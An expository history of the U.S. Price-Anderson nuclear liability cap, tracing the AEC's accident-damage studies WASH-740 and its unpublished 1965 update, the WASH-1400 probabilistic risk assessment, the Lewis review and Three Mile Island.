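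Mazuzan and Walker find no sign that the new figures affected the committee's view of the limit. The AEC was no longer arguing about it. On 4 June the commissioners had decided not to question the main features of Anderson's bill, because detailed comments might lead to more study and delay the bill. At the last hearing, in mid-June, with three congressmen present, Commissioner Harold Vance said that passing a bill that year was more important than which bill it was. The committee reported the bill later that month with the $500 million limit unchanged.

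### Holifield's dissent

Chet Holifield, a Democrat from California, was the only committee member to file a dissent. He thought the bill would encourage private companies to take undue risks with public health and safety. He cited Libby's worst case and the refusal of "hardheaded" insurers to cover reactors in full. He told his colleagues that a vote for the bill was a gamble with hundreds of thousands of lives in every city where companies built reactors. He wanted the government to build them at isolated sites until people knew more.

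The insurers' refusal is weaker evidence than Holifield suggested, because their $60 million limit didn't depend on how likely they thought a catastrophe was. His figure of hundreds of thousands of lives was also far above Libby's 20 to 50 deaths, but Libby was describing a small reactor in a moderately populated area. Libby had also said that a reactor producing millions of kilowatts of heat could spread harmful doses 10 to 50 miles. Near a large city, as many people as Holifield feared for could easily live within that range. His proposal for remote sites would have reduced the damage from an accident, which no cap could do.

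Holifield was also promoting a rival programme through a bill, sponsored with Senator Albert Gore, that directed the AEC to build and run several prototype reactors itself. The Democrats treated this bill and the indemnity bill as a package. On 24 July the House voted 203 to 191 to send the Gore-Holifield bill back to committee, and the Democratic leaders then declined to bring up the indemnity bill before Congress adjourned. The indemnity bill failed in 1956 because of a dispute over who should build reactors. The $500 million limit had little to do with the failure and was still in the bill when Congress returned to it in 1957.

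### Was the figure arbitrary?

Ramey's method was arbitrary. If he had started from a range of zero to $2 billion, the same reasoning would have given $1 billion. Anderson's reasons explain why he wanted a ceiling, but they would have supported $400 million or $700 million about as well. The figure also did not change with the evidence. Ramey proposed it before Libby testified, and it stayed the same when the top of the official range rose from $200 million to $900 million.

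Defenders of the cap can accept all this. The U.S. Supreme Court, upholding the cap in 1978, acknowledged that any ceiling based on such imponderables would be arbitrary in one sense, but held that this didn't make it unconstitutional. It read the legislative history as treating the $560 million total as a "starting point" that wasn't assumed to cover every accident. Anderson's bill had allowed for more federal money if Congress approved it after an accident. In 1965 the Joint Committee described the limit mainly as a way to bring a disaster back to Congress for review, and cited the relief that followed the 1947 Texas City explosion.

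On this view, Congress didn't need to know the worst case in 1956. It had to promise enough to start paying victims, and could decide about the rest once it knew how much damage there was. That's a sensible way to handle a loss nobody can estimate, and a better argument for the cap than Libby's figures. But the AEC's unlimited promise would also have made a worst-case estimate unnecessary, and it would have given victims a right to the money without another vote in Congress.

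The defence is also hard to reconcile with Anderson's worry about the budget, because the limit didn't protect the Treasury if Congress was sure to pay for damage above it. But if Congress might not pay, victims carried a risk that nobody had measured. Leaving that decision to a future Congress probably made the bill easier to pass.

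## WASH-740: the 1957 damage estimates and what they changed

In July 1956, as the indemnity bill stalled in Congress, Anderson asked the AEC for a comprehensive report on the damage a runaway reactor could cause. The Joint Committee wanted to see every assumption and the reason for it. Harold Price and his deputy, Frank Pittman, had a plan by mid-August but warned that researchers could do "little more than make intelligent guesses" on several crucial points. Nobody knew much about how violently a reactor might explode, how much radioactive material would escape, or how the air would disperse it.

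The AEC gave the job to Brookhaven National Laboratory, which nine universities ran under contract. Kenneth Downes, an engineer there, led the project. The resulting report, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical possibilities and consequences of major accidents in large nuclear power plants* (1957), soon became known by its document number, WASH-740. The commissioners received it on 15 March 1957, ten days before the Joint Committee opened hearings on a new version of the bill.

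### From a burst core to a dollar figure

Brookhaven's scientists modeled a hypothetical reactor, meant to be typical, that produced 500 megawatts of heat, or 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity. It stood inside a containment building near a large body of water, about 30 miles from a major city, with the site boundary 2,000 feet away. They assumed that it had run for 180 days before the accident, long enough for its fission products to build up almost fully. They then estimated how much of this material would escape, where the weather would carry it, what doses people would receive and how much property would become unusable. Their totals cover only losses to the public, not damage to the plant or harm to its workers.

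They considered three releases:

- **Contained release.** All the fission products leave the core but stay inside the containment building. In the best conditions nobody outside gets hurt, and the public loss consists of evacuation costs and payments for land that people can't use.
- **Volatile release.** The gases and iodine, which escape most easily, all reach the atmosphere, along with 1% of the strontium. Between 2 and 900 people receive lethal doses, and another 10 to 13,000 are likely to be injured.
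- **Half release.** Half of all the fission products reach the atmosphere. The accident kills between 0 and 3,400 people, injures between 0 and 43,000, and does between $500,000 and about $7 billion of property damage.

The ranges are wide because WASH-740 modeled each outdoor release in four kinds of weather (dry or rainy, by day or by night) and with two particle sizes. On a still, dry night a radioactive cloud can stay concentrated near the ground, while rain can wash it out onto farms and streets. In the half release, these conditions alone changed the property damage by a factor of 14,000, so knowing exactly how a reactor would fail was not enough to estimate the damage.

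The estimated cost of an accident also depended on how much contamination people would tolerate. *Exposure Criteria for Estimating the Consequences of a Catastrophe*, a paper from the same laboratory, proposed thresholds for a release of all types of fission products, measured in curies (a unit of radioactivity) per square metre a day after the accident. Above 0.01 curies, everyone would have to leave. Between 0.001 and 0.01, the authorities would have to restrict outdoor work and the use of land, and between 0.0001 and 0.001 they might have to destroy some crops. The paper called estimates of the effects on land use "necessarily rather crude". Stricter thresholds would have covered more land and so raised the cost of the same accident. According to Nuclear Monitor (2007), a newsletter critical of nuclear power, contamination in WASH-740's worst case could reach 150,000 square miles, about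 the area of Montana.

The worst-case estimate was far higher than any the AEC had given Congress before. In June 1956 Fields had estimated that a complete release at a plant of 200 electrical megawatts would cause at most $900 million in damage. Nine months later, Brookhaven's figure was nearly eight times as high, for a plant no larger and a 50 percent release. It also exceeded the secret $5 billion estimate that Anderson had dismissed as a collection of guesses.

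The $7 billion estimate in WASH-740 wasn't an upper limit. The scientists chose pessimistic values where they were very unsure, but said that some extreme combinations of weather and other conditions could do more damage. They couldn't calculate a maximum from the existing data and refused to give one. Congress therefore couldn't have used the study to set a cap high enough for any accident.

### Estimating the probability

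The scientists thought the probability of a catastrophe was "exceedingly low", but said that nobody knew exactly how low and that probably nobody ever would. They considered estimating it from operating experience, from the separate factors that might cause or prevent an accident, and from expert judgment.

Reactors had run since 1942 with what the scientists called a remarkable safety record, but the record was too short to support a reliable accident rate. It was also an uncertain guide to the safety of future reactors. Early designers knew little about possible accidents, so they allowed wide safety margins, and the new field had attracted very capable people. Research might make later reactors safer still, but the industry was developing several new types with unknown problems, the equipment would age, and years without an accident might make operators complacent.

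Combining separate factors had a different problem. Suppose an accident can reach the public only if three barriers fail, and each fails once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a million times. If whatever breaks the first barrier also breaks the other two, they will fail together once in 100 times. Brookhaven's scientists knew of ways this might happen. Metals in the core could react explosively with the cooling water, perhaps strongly enough to rupture the containment. No one knew how years of radiation would weaken the reactor's materials. Other factors lowered the risk. Most designs naturally tended to lose power as they heated up, and a release would do the most harm only in unfavorable weather. The scientists could list all these factors but couldn't put dependable numbers on them.

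That left expert judgment, and many of the experts wouldn't cooperate. Some thought such a calculation was impossible. Others worried that a number would make their judgment look better informed than it was. A few were willing to give rough figures:

| Accident | Yearly chance per reactor |
|---|---|
| Major core damage, with no release from the reactor vessel | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Significant release from the vessel, with none outside the containment | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
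| Major release outside the containment | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion |

These are elicited probabilities, based on people's judgment instead of counts of events or a model of a system. Brookhaven's scientists said the numbers reflected a "feeling" and had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

The experts disagreed most about the likelihood of a release that escaped the containment, the accident that mattered most for the cap. Their estimates for it differed by a factor of 10,000, compared with a factor of 10 for a release that stayed inside. The pessimistic ends of the two ranges imply that the containment would fail in about one such accident in 100, while the optimistic ends imply one in 100,000. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to have been about whether the containment would hold. The ranges also leave out the experts who declined to answer, who may have been the least confident.

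From the most pessimistic estimate, the scientists calculated an ordinary person's risk, which they admitted was highly speculative. They assumed 100 reactors, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of an accident that killed 3,000 people:

**100 × 1/100,000 × 3,000 = 3 deaths a year on average**

Averaged over about 150 million Americans, the estimated risk of dying in a reactor accident was about 1 in 50 million per person per year. WASH-740 put the chance of dying in a car accident at 1 in 5,000.

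The arithmetic is right, but three deaths a year is the average for one accident every thousand years that kills 3,000 people at once, and a liability cap applies to that one accident. The risk of 1 in 50 million is also an average that includes people who live hundreds of miles from any reactor, so those who live near one face a higher risk.

### What the estimates meant for the price

Multiplying the worst-case property damage by the experts' probabilities gives an expected annual loss of between $70,000 and $7 per reactor. The 1957 cap would have split it like this:

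| Who would bear the loss | Share of $7 billion | Expected annual loss at 1 in 100,000 | Expected annual loss at 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | $60 million | $600 | 6 cents |
| Government | $500 million | $5,000 | 50 cents |
| Victims, unless Congress paid more | $6.44 billion | $64,400 | $6.44 |
| Total | $7 billion | $70,000 | $7 |

An underwriter couldn't set a price from a range of 6 cents to $600, and the government couldn't have used it to set a fee for its own layer. These totals are also too high for any given probability, because they assume that every major release does the worst damage. In more favorable weather, a half release could cause as little as $500,000 in damage.

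About $187,500 of Dresden's yearly premium was for claims, more than 300 times the $600 that the most pessimistic expert estimate would justify for a full-limit loss. Smaller accidents explain some of the gap, because a release that stayed inside the containment could still lead to claims for evacuation and lost use of land. One such accident every 1,000 years, if it used up the whole policy, would add $60,000 a year to expected claims. The insurers would still have been collecting about three times as much for claims as the experts' most pessimistic figures could justify.

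The experts' probabilities were guesses too, so this doesn't show that the insurers were overcharging, and it gave them little reason to change their prices.

### The hearings and the vote in 1957

Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, opened the testimony on 25 March. He and Libby had agreed that the agency should stress how hypothetical the accidents were. Strauss told the Joint Committee that experts thought a major accident was extremely unlikely, and that the government and industry had every reason to prevent one. But he also said the study showed how important it was to pass the indemnity bill.

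Strauss needed both of the study's findings: the low probability made it reasonable to license reactors, and the large damage explained why companies wanted protection. The findings are consistent if companies worry more about ruin than about average losses. An expected loss of $70,000 a year wouldn't stop a utility from building a plant, but a small chance of owing $7 billion might. This explains why companies would want a cap, but not why it should be $560 million.

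The next day Francis McCune of General Electric told the committee that his company would stop work on Dresden if Congress didn't pass an indemnity law that session. All its civilian nuclear contracts allowed it to stop if it couldn't get liability protection, and he expected other manufacturers to reach the same conclusion. There was some reason to doubt the threat, because industry representatives had assured Strauss in 1956, after the first bill failed, that the delay wouldn't hold up their reactors. But Strauss also told Republican leaders that companies were still investing because they were confident the bill would pass, so continued construction didn't prove that they could do without indemnity.

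Holifield used the study against the bill and was again the only dissenter when the committee approved it on 9 May. He called the bill a substantial subsidy and cited the study's worst case to argue that the government could be liable for several billion dollars. The bill limited the government's promise to $500 million, so his argument assumed that a later Congress would pay for damage above the cap. On the House floor he said that the money mattered little compared with the danger to human lives, and he stressed how little experts knew about the probability of an accident.

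That was probably his best argument. If the experts' figures were right, the government's $500 million promise was worth at most $5,000 a year per reactor, hardly a substantial subsidy. Holifield's case depended on distrusting those figures, and Brookhaven's scientists had said the figures had no factual basis. But the same uncertainty meant Holifield couldn't say how large the subsidy was.

He also proposed barring the AEC from licensing any reactor that its safety advisers had reported against. The House rejected this and passed the bill on a voice vote, after a debate in which it struggled to keep enough members in the chamber. President Eisenhower signed the Act on 2 September.

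The limit stayed at $560 million, which would have covered 8% of the worst-case property damage and left nothing for deaths and injuries. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), the sequel to the official history of early nuclear regulation, describes the study's effect on the legislation as slight. The main changes since 1956 came from a separate dispute over how openly the AEC licensed reactors. Anderson added requirements for a permanent committee of safety advisers, public reports from that committee, and a hearing on every reactor.

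If anything, the study supported the unlimited indemnity that the AEC had proposed in April 1956, since Brookhaven couldn't calculate the maximum damage. But by January 1957 the AEC had drafted its own bill similar to Anderson's, and it didn't reopen the question when the study arrived.

### The second study

The 1957 Act covered reactors that the AEC licensed before August 1967. In 1963 Jersey Central Power and Light asked whether that included a plant with a construction permit but no operating license by that date. The AEC proposed an amendment to make clear that it did, and the coal industry saw an opportunity to object. Congressman John Saylor, who represented a coal district in Pennsylvania, asked why taxpayers should underwrite the insurance if reactors were as safe as the AEC claimed.

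At a hearing on the amendment in 1964, Holifield casually asked whether the AEC would update the Brookhaven study before seeking a longer extension. James Ramey, who had suggested the $500 million in 1956 and was now an AEC commissioner, said yes. Brookhaven took on the work in July, again under Downes, and hoped to finish in three months. Clifford Beck, a physicist and the AEC's deputy director of regulation, led the committee that supervised it.

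Some members of that committee expected better results than in 1957 because reactors now had more safety equipment, but the reactors were also much larger. The new study assumed a plant of 1,000 electrical megawatts, five to ten times the size of the one in the 1957 study. It also assumed that the core melted, the safety systems failed and a large hole opened in the containment. Downes said that radioactivity could then spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania.

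According to Walker, one early estimate put the deaths at up to 45,000, and a later draft put the property damage at $17 billion. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* adds a figure of 100,000 injuries. The death estimate is about 13 times that of the 1957 study, and the estimates for injuries and property damage are a little over twice as high. At a meeting in December 1964, Brookhaven's scientists had spoken of consequences 40 to 100 times worse than in 1957. The estimates evidently varied a lot with what the scientists measured and assumed. The scientists soon decided to leave casualties out of the report because the figures were very uncertain and would cause a strong reaction.

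Brookhaven's scientists declined to estimate a probability at all, so Beck hired a firm called Planning Research Corporation. From 1,500 reactor-years of operation, it concluded with 95% confidence that the chance of a catastrophe was no higher than 1 in 500 per reactor-year. One can reproduce this figure from a record with no catastrophes. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of getting through 1,500 reactor-years without one is:

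**(1 − p)^1500**

This falls to 5% when p is about 1 in 500. The firm thought the true chance was smaller, but the record was too short to prove it. Showing with the same confidence that the chance was below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 reactor-years without a catastrophe, or 3,000 years with 100 reactors running.

*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes a much lower estimate in the drafts, calculated from expert judgment, failure data and diagrams of reactor systems. It gave probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion (a 1 followed by 16 zeros) per reactor-year. The AEC's regulatory staff judged these estimates useless. For a $17 billion accident, the limit of 1 in 500 gives an expected loss of up to $34 million a year, while the lowest estimate gives less than a thousandth of a cent.

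Insurers had, however, charged close to what the 1-in-500 limit implies. For a $60 million policy, the limit allows an expected loss of up to $120,000 a year, compared with the $187,500 for claims in Dresden's premium. The underwriters hadn't calculated their price this way, and in 1957 they had an even shorter operating record. But the comparison suggests that their price was reasonable for someone who relied only on that record and not on the experts' much lower figures.

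### Why the AEC didn't publish it

The study put the AEC in an awkward position. If Brookhaven assumed that the safety systems worked, almost no radioactive material would escape and the industry would hardly need indemnity. Assuming that they failed would give opponents of nuclear power a new and much more frightening figure. Stanley Szawlewicz, an official in the division that promoted reactors, suggested studying "reasonable accidents" instead of the worst case, but the study's supervisors never seriously considered this.

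Beck proposed two public reports. A short one would tell Congress in general terms that the results were worse than in 1957, and a technical one with the numbers would follow some months later. In January 1965 he showed drafts to the Atomic Industrial Forum's safety committee, whose members questioned the assumptions and wanted only a few general phrases published. The AEC's commissioners first heard about the problem from Beck in March. They feared that the worst-case figures would slow the growth of nuclear power.

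One of them, the lawyer John Palfrey, wanted to publish the study. He pointed out that the AEC was considering reactors in cities while telling Congress that companies still needed indemnity. In effect, it was saying that the risk was small enough to impose on a large population but too big for the manufacturers to accept. He argued that withholding the study would make this contradiction look even worse.

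Palfrey was right that the two positions were awkward to hold together, though they don't strictly contradict each other. A company can reasonably refuse a small chance of bankruptcy even when the average harm to the public is low. But people living near the plant also face a small chance of disaster and could object for the same reason.

In the end, after showing Holifield a draft, the AEC sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, wrote on 18 June 1965 that a major accident was now even less likely, but that its consequences could be "substantially more" than in the first study. He gave no figures, but concluded that these answers "do not decrease but rather accentuate the need for Price-Anderson extension". Greater possible damage was a reason to keep protecting companies, but also a reason to give victims a larger fund, which Seaborg didn't propose.

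Beck and Palfrey went along with the decision. Ramey persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to report on the study. When David Pesonen, an opponent of a planned reactor in California, asked for a copy that August, Palfrey replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". Pesonen accused the AEC in *The Nation* of suppressing the study. Walker thinks publication would have taught engineers little, since the main finding was that a bigger reactor could do more damage if everything failed. But he calls the decision inept as well as ill-advised, because too many people already knew about the study for it to stay secret.

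The AEC had some reason to fear publicity. Time magazine later judged that the first study's worst case had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any other argument. According to Nuclear Monitor, the second study became public in 1973, after the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, requested it. By then the AEC had begun WASH-1400, which was meant to supply the missing probabilities. Wellock traces WASH-1400 partly to Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, who had asked for the second study while it was still unpublished. The AEC refused but promised him a new study instead.

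### The 1965 renewal

Congress renewed the Act in 1965 for another ten years without seeing the $17 billion estimate. The cap stayed at $560 million, about 3% of the new worst case. At the hearings in June, Joint Committee members focused more on how much of that sum private insurers would provide. Holifield wanted insurers to raise their share from $60 million to $100 million and hoped they would eventually replace the government. The insurers raised it only to $74 million but promised to try to reach $100 million within ten years. Since any increase reduced the government's share, victims would get no more money if insurers became more confident and covered more.

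The coal industry attacked the subsidy but mostly avoided the subject of safety. That spring it had made an informal truce with the AEC, whose officials agreed in return not to criticise coal plants for air pollution. Coal representatives complained that companies paid the government much less for indemnity than private cover would have cost had it been available. Committee members accepted that this was a subsidy and defended it as a way to develop a new source of energy. They could make that argument without an accident probability, though they would have needed one to estimate the size of the subsidy.

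A witness named Ackerman also objected that indemnity made utilities less careful about safety. In a letter to Holifield, the AEC's reactor safety advisers argued that many of the shutdowns Ackerman cited as signs of faulty design or operation were for routine refuelling and inspection, and that the operating records showed utilities taking their responsibilities seriously. This was some evidence that indemnity hadn't made utilities careless, but no American utilities ran large reactors without it, so a comparison wasn't possible.

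The AEC had also found a flaw that could keep victims from getting even the $560 million. Victims could collect under the Act only if someone was legally liable under state law. In some states they might have to prove that the reactor's owner had been negligent, which could be very hard after an accident that destroyed the plant. David Cavers, a Harvard law professor, had warned in 1964 that if nobody could prove fault, none of the money would be available. Congress renewed the Act without fixing this, and the Joint Committee promised to return to it as soon as practicable.

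## WASH-1400: calculating accident probabilities from component failures

In the summer of 1972, the AEC began the study it had promised Gravel. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it, and about 60 people spent three years and $4 million on it. They published a draft in August 1974, in time for the debate over renewing the Price-Anderson Act, and a final version in October 1975, after the NRC had taken over as sponsor. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) is better known as WASH-1400. The NRC calls it the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which estimates how often accidents will happen by combining the failure probabilities of a system's parts.

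At first, nobody was sure that this would work. Similar calculations for other systems had usually given failure rates far lower than experience showed, and the AEC warned Rasmussen in its instructions that the results would be imprecise in places. But unlike Brookhaven's scientists in 1957, his team had better methods, which the Defense Department and NASA had developed, and finished plants to study. The team chose Surry in Virginia, a pressurised-water reactor, and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, a boiling-water reactor.

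Conventionally, engineers gave a plant enough backup equipment to meet a set standard and didn't analyze what would happen if all of it failed. WASH-1400 treated every failure as possible and gave each one a probability.

### Event trees and fault trees

The team had no core meltdowns to count, but they could find out how often pumps, valves and diesel generators failed. They used two kinds of diagram to calculate the probability of an accident from those failure rates.

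An event tree starts with one failure and maps what could follow, splitting in two at each safety system depending on whether the system works. A simplified example in WASH-1400 starts with a large pipe break, then branches for electric power, emergency cooling, the equipment that removes radioactivity from the air, and the containment. Four systems that can each work or fail give 16 outcomes, but the other systems can't run without power, which rules out about half of those outcomes. Each remaining path is an accident sequence. Its probability is the chance of the pipe break multiplied by the chance of each later failure, given what has already gone wrong.

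A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to its possible causes. For example, the safety systems lose power if either the alternating or the direct current fails. If each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, the chance of losing power is about the sum of the two, or 1 in 500. The alternating current fails only if the outside grid and the plant's own diesel generators both fail, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities. The analyst continues down the tree until every branch ends in a part whose failure rate is known.

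A few hundred reactor-years of operation had produced too few failures to estimate most of these rates. The team took many of them from coal, oil and chemical plants, and raised them for parts that would have to work in radiation or hot steam. Most rates could have been wrong by a factor of 3 to 10 in either direction. To see how much this mattered, the team had a computer repeatedly pick random values from these ranges and recalculate the result.

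### One sequence, step by step

One of the most important sequences at Surry begins when the plant loses power from the grid. The fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so backup pumps must supply water to carry the heat away. The core melts if those pumps fail and nobody restores outside power in time. NRC figures for each step are:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The plant loses outside power | 0.2 per year |
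| The backup pumps fail | 0.00015 |
| Outside power stays off for more than about an hour | 0.2 |

**0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006 per year, or about 1 in 170,000**

In half of these cases, power would return within three hours, soon enough to run the equipment that removes radioactivity inside the containment. That leaves 3 chances in a million of a core melt without this equipment running. In about 60% of those cases, pressure would burst the containment and cause one of the larger releases. In about 20%, the core would melt through the floor, and the soil would trap most of the radioactivity.

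The analyst can't simply multiply ordinary failure rates, because losing outside power also makes the backup pumps more likely to fail. The pumps fail 4 times in 100,000 when outside power is available and nearly four times as often when it isn't, largely because some of them run on electricity and Surry's two reactors shared one of their emergency generators. Using the ordinary rate would have understated the probability of the sequence by a factor of nearly four.

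The team also found some cheap ways to reduce the risk. At Surry, the largest releases were most likely to start with the failure of two valves that kept high-pressure water out of a low-pressure pipe. One of them could fail without anyone noticing. Testing each valve separately every month would have made this accident about 20 times less likely.

Adding up the sequences gives a core melt about once in 17,000 reactor-years at Surry and once in 34,000 at Peach Bottom. The country had about twice as many pressurised-water reactors as boiling-water ones, so the team's average for American reactors was once in 20,000 reactor-years. Small pipe breaks contributed far more to the risk at Surry than large ones. At Peach Bottom, nearly all the risk came from events that force a shutdown, followed by a failure to stop the reactor or remove its heat.

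### From a melted core to deaths and dollars

The team grouped the accidents into nine release categories for pressurised-water reactors and five for boiling-water reactors, by how much radioactivity would escape, when, and at what height. About two-thirds of core melts at Surry fell into a category in which the core melts through the floor and only 0.002% of its iodine reaches the air. The two worst categories, in which 70% of the iodine escapes, made up about 15% of core melts.

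For each release, a computer then calculated where the wind would carry 54 radioactive isotopes and what doses people would receive. The team used 90 samples of real weather from six sites and census data for the areas around 68 sites. They assumed that people within about 25 miles downwind would evacuate. They worked through 140,000 combinations of release, weather and number of people exposed, and multiplied the three probabilities to get the probability of each combination.

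Property damage included evacuation, relocation, cleanup, lost crops and unusable land. As in WASH-740, the total depended on how much contamination people would accept. The team used a limit of 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) over 30 years for cities. Doubling the limit would have cut the contaminated area to a quarter, while lowering it to 10 rem would have made the area two and a half times as large.

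### The main results

The table gives the yearly chance, for one reactor, of an accident at least as bad as the figure in each column:

| Yearly chance per reactor | Early deaths | Early illnesses | Later cancer deaths per year | Property damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 (any core melt) | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 | under $100 million |
| 1 in 1 million | under 1 | 300 | 170 | $900 million |
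| 1 in 10 million | 110 | 3,000 | 460 | $3 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 900 | 14,000 | 860 | $8 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3,300 | 45,000 | 1,500 | $14 billion |

The team thought these probabilities could be wrong by about a factor of five in either direction, so the chance of a core melt could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. They gave a factor of four either way for early deaths, and a range from one-fifth to twice the stated figure for property damage.

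The worst accident combines the largest release, the worst weather and a wind blowing toward a crowded area. WASH-1400 estimated that fewer than 1 in 10 core melts would cause the largest release, that the worst weather occurred less than 10% of the time, and that fewer than 1 in 100 directions from a reactor led to an area that crowded. Multiplying these estimates gives the worst accident a probability below 1 in 10,000 even after a core melts. Most core melts would do less than $1 million of damage outside the plant.

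Lawmakers could use a table like this to choose a cap. WASH-1400 puts the chance of $150 million in property damage at about 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, and the chance of $900 million at 1 in a million. Interpolating between these gives a rate for property damage above the $560 million cap of about once in 500,000 reactor-years, or once in 5,000 years with 100 reactors. This estimate excludes claims for deaths and illnesses.

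If WASH-1400 was right, core melts accounted for very little of the price of nuclear liability insurance. By 1978 insurers offered $140 million of coverage per site. At one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected loss from core melts would be $7,000 a year per reactor, even if every melt used up the whole policy. At the premiums per dollar of coverage that insurers charged in 1957 and 1998, a policy of that size would have cost very roughly $300,000 to $600,000 a year.

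WASH-1400's worst case was close to WASH-740's, which had 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage, or about $12 billion after inflation. WASH-1400's executive summary nevertheless said the consequences of an accident would be smaller than earlier studies had led people to believe. That was fair for a typical core melt but not for the worst case. The main change was that WASH-1400 calculated a probability for the worst case. The result was 1 in a billion, at the optimistic end of the range that experts had guessed in 1957.

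The executive summary also made the worst case look less severe than the main report did. It gave the 3,300 early deaths but left out the possible 1,500 cancer deaths a year afterward, and it listed later cancers only for accidents with a probability of at least 1 in a million. According to the main report, the cancers would continue for about 30 years, which makes 45,000 cancer deaths in total. The *Introductory Note* by CCNR, a Canadian group critical of nuclear power, gives the same total. The summary's best-known comparison, that 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people, counted only early deaths.

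### Where the calculation could go wrong

Like Brookhaven's scientists in 1957, critics worried most about common-cause failures, in which one event disables several systems at once. Rasmussen's team searched for such failures at every stage, but sometimes had to guess. They estimated that the strongest earthquake a plant was designed to survive would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging any one safety system. A core melt would generally require damage to two. The chance of that was 1 in a million if the failures were independent, and 1 in 1,000 if one always accompanied the other. The team had no good evidence for either assumption, so they chose a value midway between the two on a logarithmic scale, about 1 in 30,000, and noted that it could be wrong by a factor of 30. They concluded that earthquakes would melt a core about once in 10 million reactor-years.

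In March 1975, between the draft and final versions of WASH-1400, a common-cause failure happened at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. A worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to insulation, and the fire burned through cables serving several safety systems. The WASH-1400 team had judged that fires added little to the risk. Using what happened at Browns Ferry, they now calculated a chance of about 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year that a fire would melt a core, a fifth of the chance from all other causes together. They kept their original judgment because the increase was within their margin of error. That's a reasonable defence of the total, but they had still missed a substantial cause of accidents until a fire nearly led to one.

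WASH-1400 included many operator mistakes, such as forgetting to reopen a valve or misunderstanding what was happening. But operators could also improvise, as they did at Browns Ferry when they found other ways to cool the reactor. The team mostly left improvisation out because they couldn't quantify it, which made accidents look more likely.

The team also had no way to prove that its list of sequences was complete. It argued that only a melted core could cause a large release, which limited the search, and that it had screened thousands of possible paths. It left out sabotage because it had no convincing way to estimate how often people would attempt it. The Union of Concerned Scientists published a book-length critique, *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), and has since objected that plants' own risk studies neglect ageing equipment, assume that reactor vessels won't break, and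 underestimate workers' mistakes. WASH-1400 did include broken vessels, at a probability of 1 in 10 million a year, and calculated that they would need to be about 100 times as common to matter.

WASH-1400's margin of error looked too narrow. Many of the failure rates were uncertain by a factor of 10 either way, yet the study put the uncertainty in the final probabilities at only a factor of five. Uncertainty can shrink like this when errors are independent, because a rate that is too high for one part partly cancels a rate that is too low for another. The errors wouldn't cancel if they all went the same way, for example because equipment is generally harder to maintain in a nuclear plant than in a coal plant. This kind of calculation also can't allow for accident sequences that nobody has thought of.

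### The Lewis review and the NRC's response

In July 1977 the NRC asked seven specialists with a wide range of views on nuclear safety, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more widely. But the group couldn't tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. They were certain that its error bounds were "greatly understated", though they couldn't say by how much.

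The group blamed poor data, the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures, and faulty statistics. They weren't convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little to the risk as Rasmussen's team thought. They also found the study so hard to follow that outside experts couldn't check it properly. They thought the executive summary, which was the part most people read, described the rest of the study badly and understated both the consequences of accidents and the uncertainty of the probabilities. Lewis later said in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that his group had no reason to think Rasmussen had put the risk itself too high or too low.

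One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, questioned more fundamentally whether anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already shown. WASH-1400 counted almost 2,000 reactor-years of commercial and military operation without an accident that affected the public, and took this to suggest a rate below 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year. The record supported even that rate only weakly, since a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would still produce such a record about 14% of the time. The much lower estimate of 1 in 20,000 depended entirely on the calculation.

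Industry researchers thought WASH-1400 was too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the study's figures were most likely 12 times too high and at most about four times too low. It also concluded that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13, so these industry analysts largely agreed with Lewis about the uncertainty. Others in the industry did not fully agree. An Electric Power Research Institute report, cited in the 1981 journal paper *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction*, called the error bounds perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly" so.

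In January 1979 the NRC accepted the Lewis group's findings. It withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and stopped treating the study's estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. It also acknowledged the group's complaint that Rasmussen's staff had ignored or evaded some valid criticisms of the draft. It kept the method, which can still show an engineer, for example, that two valves need testing even if the estimate of overall risk is wrong by a factor of ten.

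### Three Mile Island

About half the reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted on 28 March 1979, roughly ten weeks after the NRC's statement. The pumps supplying water to remove the reactor's heat stopped, and the reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.

Rasmussen's team had identified most of the elements of the Three Mile Island accident but hadn't singled out their combination. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, according to WASH-1400, unplanned shutdowns, small leaks and human errors all contributed substantially to the risk, and they complained that the NRC's priorities didn't reflect this. Rasmussen's team also considered relief valves that stuck open, but its list of the most important accident sequences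 for Surry includes them only together with a failure to shut the reactor down. Three Mile Island also had a different design from either plant the team studied.

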